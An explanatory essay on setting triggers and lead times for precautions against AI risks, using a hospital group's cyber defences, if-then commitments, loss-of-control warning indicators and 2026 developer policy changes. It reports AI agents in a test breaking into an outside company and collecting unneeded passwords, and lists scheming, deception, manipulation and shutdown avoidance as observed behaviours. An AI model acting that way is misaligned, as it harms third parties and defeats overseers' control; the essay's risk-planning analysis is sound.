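|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times as high | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 16 times as high | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| 32 times as high | 15 | 20 | 35 |

If the group starts replacing its software today, it will finish too late in six of the nine futures. These include every future in which the dangerous level is only four times today's, even the one with the slowest growth. It would therefore help the planners a lot to know how capable an attacker's AI system needs to be.

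If they also start dividing the network today, which takes 12 months, only two of the nine futures leave them with neither protection in time. In a third future, they finish just as the danger arrives. The backups take two months, so they would be ready in all nine. They wouldn't keep the worm out, but they would help the hospitals recover.

Robust decision making can also help when the main uncertainty is how people will respond. In 2007 the US Congress was considering whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government bodies had concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, assuming that without it Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied this and 16 other assumptions and found that the guarantee would save taxpayers money if Congress compensated the uninsured at almost any level above zero. RAND could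 therefore show that the official conclusion depended on one doubtful assumption without predicting what a future Congress would do.

### Working out the lead time

A plan that changes over time needs a trigger, an observable event or measurement, fixed in advance, that starts an agreed action. Suppose a measure takes *L* months, a measured capability doubles every *D* months, and the danger begins when the capability reaches a level *K*. While people carry out the measure, the capability grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*). For the measure to be ready in time, they have to start when the capability reaches

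*T* = *K* / 2^(*L*/*D*)

If the work takes twelve months and capability doubles every four months, capability will double three times before the work is done, so the trigger for starting has to be set at one eighth of the dangerous level.

| Measure | Time needed | Trigger if *D* is 4 months | Trigger if *D* is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline backups | 2 months | 71% of the dangerous level | 82% |
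| Dividing the network | 12 months | 12.5% | 30% |
| Replacing the software | 18 months | 4.4% | 17% |

The hospital's staff put the dangerous level at a time horizon of 167 hours. On the faster trend, they should start dividing the network when AI's time horizon reaches 21 hours, and start replacing the software at about 7 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours. If the staff are right about the dangerous level and the faster trend continues, they should start replacing the software, the slowest measure, without waiting for a trigger.

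*L* also has to include the time before work begins. Suppose evaluators test new models every three months, and the hospital's board takes another three to approve the money. The network might then not be divided until 18 months after AI passes the trigger, so the trigger must drop from an eighth of the dangerous level to about a twenty-third. If evaluators tested only once a year, the capability could grow eightfold between tests.

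Measurement error is another reason to start early. If work had been set to begin at 21 hours, METR's estimate of 12 hours would not have triggered it, even though the true value could plausibly have been as high as 66 hours.

The formula fails if progress jumps. If a new model is eight times as capable as the last one, AI can go from an eighth of the dangerous level to the dangerous level in a single release, leaving no time for 12 months' work. Smaller jumps use up part of the lead time. AISI has already seen two models do substantially better on cyber tasks than its trends predicted.

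A trigger also fails when it is set above the level a test can measure reliably. A trigger of 21 hours would have had this problem until METR added longer tasks in November. The hospital can reduce the problem by also setting a date to begin work unless new evidence shows that the danger is further away. It then doesn't depend on a test to know when to start, though a jump in AI capability before that date could still leave it unprepared.

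### What a trigger should say

AI developers have adopted triggers in the form of "if-then commitments". Karnofsky helped to develop the idea in 2023 and explains it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must delay the model until certain protections are in place. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree to this, because someone who thinks the capability is decades away expects the commitment to require little more than regular testing.

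Karnofsky's main example is a model that can advise a non-specialist on making a chemical or biological weapon. The trigger for safeguards might be a greater than 10 percent chance that such a person would succeed, given perhaps $50,000 and six months. The developer could then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting this advice, and would have to store the model where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that couldn't meet both conditions should not even keep the model.

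Nobody can safely test for this capability by asking volunteers to make a weapon, so developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that fails them is probably far from the dangerous level, but passing them doesn't show how close it is. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that the commitment takes effect when test results indicate that the capability is near. The lead-time formula can be used to estimate roughly how large the buffer has to be.

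A commitment also has to specify who decides whether a model has reached the trigger. In 2024 the company that built the model mainly made this decision, sometimes with its board involved and plans for outside audits. Karnofsky expects the system will eventually need qualified independent auditors and regulation, since a company under commercial pressure has a reason to interpret an unclear result in its own favour.

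Sarma and colleagues advise against triggers that start a major response automatically. AI has passed professional examinations and mastered tests designed to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone dramatically changed policy. They would instead reassess plans when, for example, AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks or automates more than half of AI research. A review can account for unforeseen circumstances, but it takes time, which planners have to add to *L*. A sensible compromise is to make small first steps automatic and decide on major ones in a review.

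The best thing to watch depends on the harm. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures mainly on what AI can do in tests, and would base help for workers on changes in jobs and wages. But retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to set up, so a government that waited for mass unemployment before creating them would be too late.

### Warning signs that AI is escaping control

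There is no single test score for loss of control. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a February report from the Institute for Security and Technology, borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for signs of an attack. They propose seven indicators:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing the wrong goals while appearing to cooperate
- manipulation of users or operators
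- deception
- attempts to avoid shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources or access without permission
- pursuing a goal that worked in training but is wrong in a new situation
- drift, a gradual loss of safe behaviour after release

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven behaviours have already appeared, with evidence ranging from controlled experiments to products in use. Their presence alone therefore cannot serve as a future trigger. The report also sets out warning levels based on where the behaviours occur and how much harm they do.

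| Level | What observers see |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of the indicators |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated cases in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3 | Several cases in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread cases, three or more indicators in one case, deliberate concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections don't work, and harm is large with few ways to contain it |

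Assigning a level can be hard. Two officials with the same facts could report very different levels for the break-in at Hugging Face. It began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1. But the agents broke into an outside company and collected passwords they didn't need, which suggests level 4, the level for measurable harm.

The levels are also better suited to starting an emergency response than slow preparations. At level 4 the harm is already happening, so it is too late to begin 12 months of work on a network. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues leave detailed advice on risk reduction for later publications, so anyone who adopts the levels still has to decide what to do at each one.

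### How triggers worked in 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its best-known trigger for stopping training. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company had promised to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation for the change. No test result or incident prompted it.

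GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections. The new policy requires regular reports on overall risk and a detailed list of nonbinding safety goals. Anthropic also promised to match a competitor's protections if they are more effective and cost about the same. The reports may help outsiders notice problems, but unlike the old pledge, they don't commit the company to a particular action at a particular point.

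OpenAI, by contrast, acted on a threshold it had set in advance. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that after tests and expert assessments of its unreleased model Astra, the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

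On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the model did meet the threshold. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had acted 25 days earlier, when it only suspected this, which is how a buffer should work. But OpenAI had also chosen the threshold, run the tests and interpreted the results itself.

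The Hugging Face break-in prompted a pause that covered many activities, whereas the Critical threshold had applied to one model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on its research computers for work in which they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later allowed some of this work to resume under tighter controls.

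On 18 August OpenAI announced a further pause. It had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release (Gonzales, 2026, *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold*). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited both the break-in and Astra's possible Critical rating as reasons. Outsiders can't tell whether either alone would have led to the pause.

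These few cases suggest that fixed thresholds can work for a danger that a company already knows how to test for. Incidents can reveal dangers that nobody has written a rule for, but only after something has gone wrong. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, had warned in March that developers' policies concentrated on prevention and lacked triggers for less clear-cut situations, such as a model that copies itself to outside computers but can't improve itself, which would leave people unsure how dangerous it was.

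### When a company moves its own threshold

A company that sets its own threshold can change it when the threshold becomes inconvenient. On the day OpenAI announced the training pause, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its safety framework. Astra was then close to the framework's highest level. According to Karnofsky, the version in force in 2024 allowed further development only of models that rated "high" or below after safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI said a model rated Critical needed stronger safeguards during development and before release. The two rules could have the same effect if the safeguards lower the rating enough, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the rating after safeguards.

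Thresholds can also move before anyone has written them down. The essay *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that in 2020 people might have promised to pause if AI appeared to deceive its developers or pretended to share their goals. It argues that AI has since done this or come close, so developers should pause now. Imagining such past promises is a useful test of whether people have become used to warning signs. But it's easy to invent a promise that nobody made, and people in 2020 might have chosen a threshold that later research showed to be a poor sign of danger.

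Companies should change their rules when they learn something, and the July break-in gave OpenAI good reasons to do so. But a company could apply stricter rules immediately and weaker ones only to models it has not yet started to train, so that it could not loosen a threshold for a model that had just reached it.

### False alarms

Acting early sometimes means taking precautions against a danger that never arrives. Suppose 10 percent of tests are followed by a danger within a year. A trigger for precautions goes off in 90 percent of those cases, but also in 20 percent of the others. It goes off in 27 percent of all cases, and the danger follows in only a third of those. Even so, the precaution is worthwhile if it would prevent the entire loss and costs less than a third of that loss.

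Mengesha notes that repeated false alarms also damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax the standard, while missed alarms allow harm to build up unnoticed. A planner can reduce both problems by using several triggers. The hospital might prepare its backups at the earliest sign, approve a design for the divided network at the next, and spend most of the money only when separate tests agree. An early false alarm would then waste little money, but the plan works only if the later triggers leave enough time for the expensive work.

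### Competition between developers

Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge is a more serious objection. In the new policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company argues that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused could also no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

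Karnofsky had expected this problem. He suggested that an early voluntary commitment could include an escape clause that would release a company if a rival without such a commitment was close to building a more capable model. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so he is not a neutral judge of how much freedom these companies need. His proposal is still narrower than dropping the pledge, because the company would have to point to a particular rival.

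The competition argument is also hard to test, since each company can use the others as a reason to continue. OpenAI did slow Astra while its rivals were free to continue, which shows that a company will sometimes delay alone, but not that OpenAI would accept a delay long enough to lose its lead. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outside observers now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans.

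Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a register of if-then plans. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state in advance how they would respond to a set of scenarios. The authority could look for gaps and conflicting plans, and companies might deposit money and lose it if they failed to act. In experiments based on climate change, players who didn't know where a catastrophic threshold lay stopped contributing enough to avoid it, even though they wanted to cooperate. Knowing how others will respond might make cooperation easier.

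Mengesha thinks transparency could help considerably even if promises are not legally binding. Anthropic's experience gives some reason to doubt this, because the company dropped a pledge it had made publicly. The deposits would probably matter more than the register, but an authority would need the power to collect them and to decide when a company had broken its promise. It would also need power over every leading developer, or companies outside the scheme would gain the advantage that Anthropic feared.

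The hospital group can't wait for such a scheme. A developer's pause may give it a few extra weeks, but the group needs 18 months to replace its software, and it doesn't control when the pause ends. It should set its own triggers, name the person who will act on them, and set aside the money before they go off.
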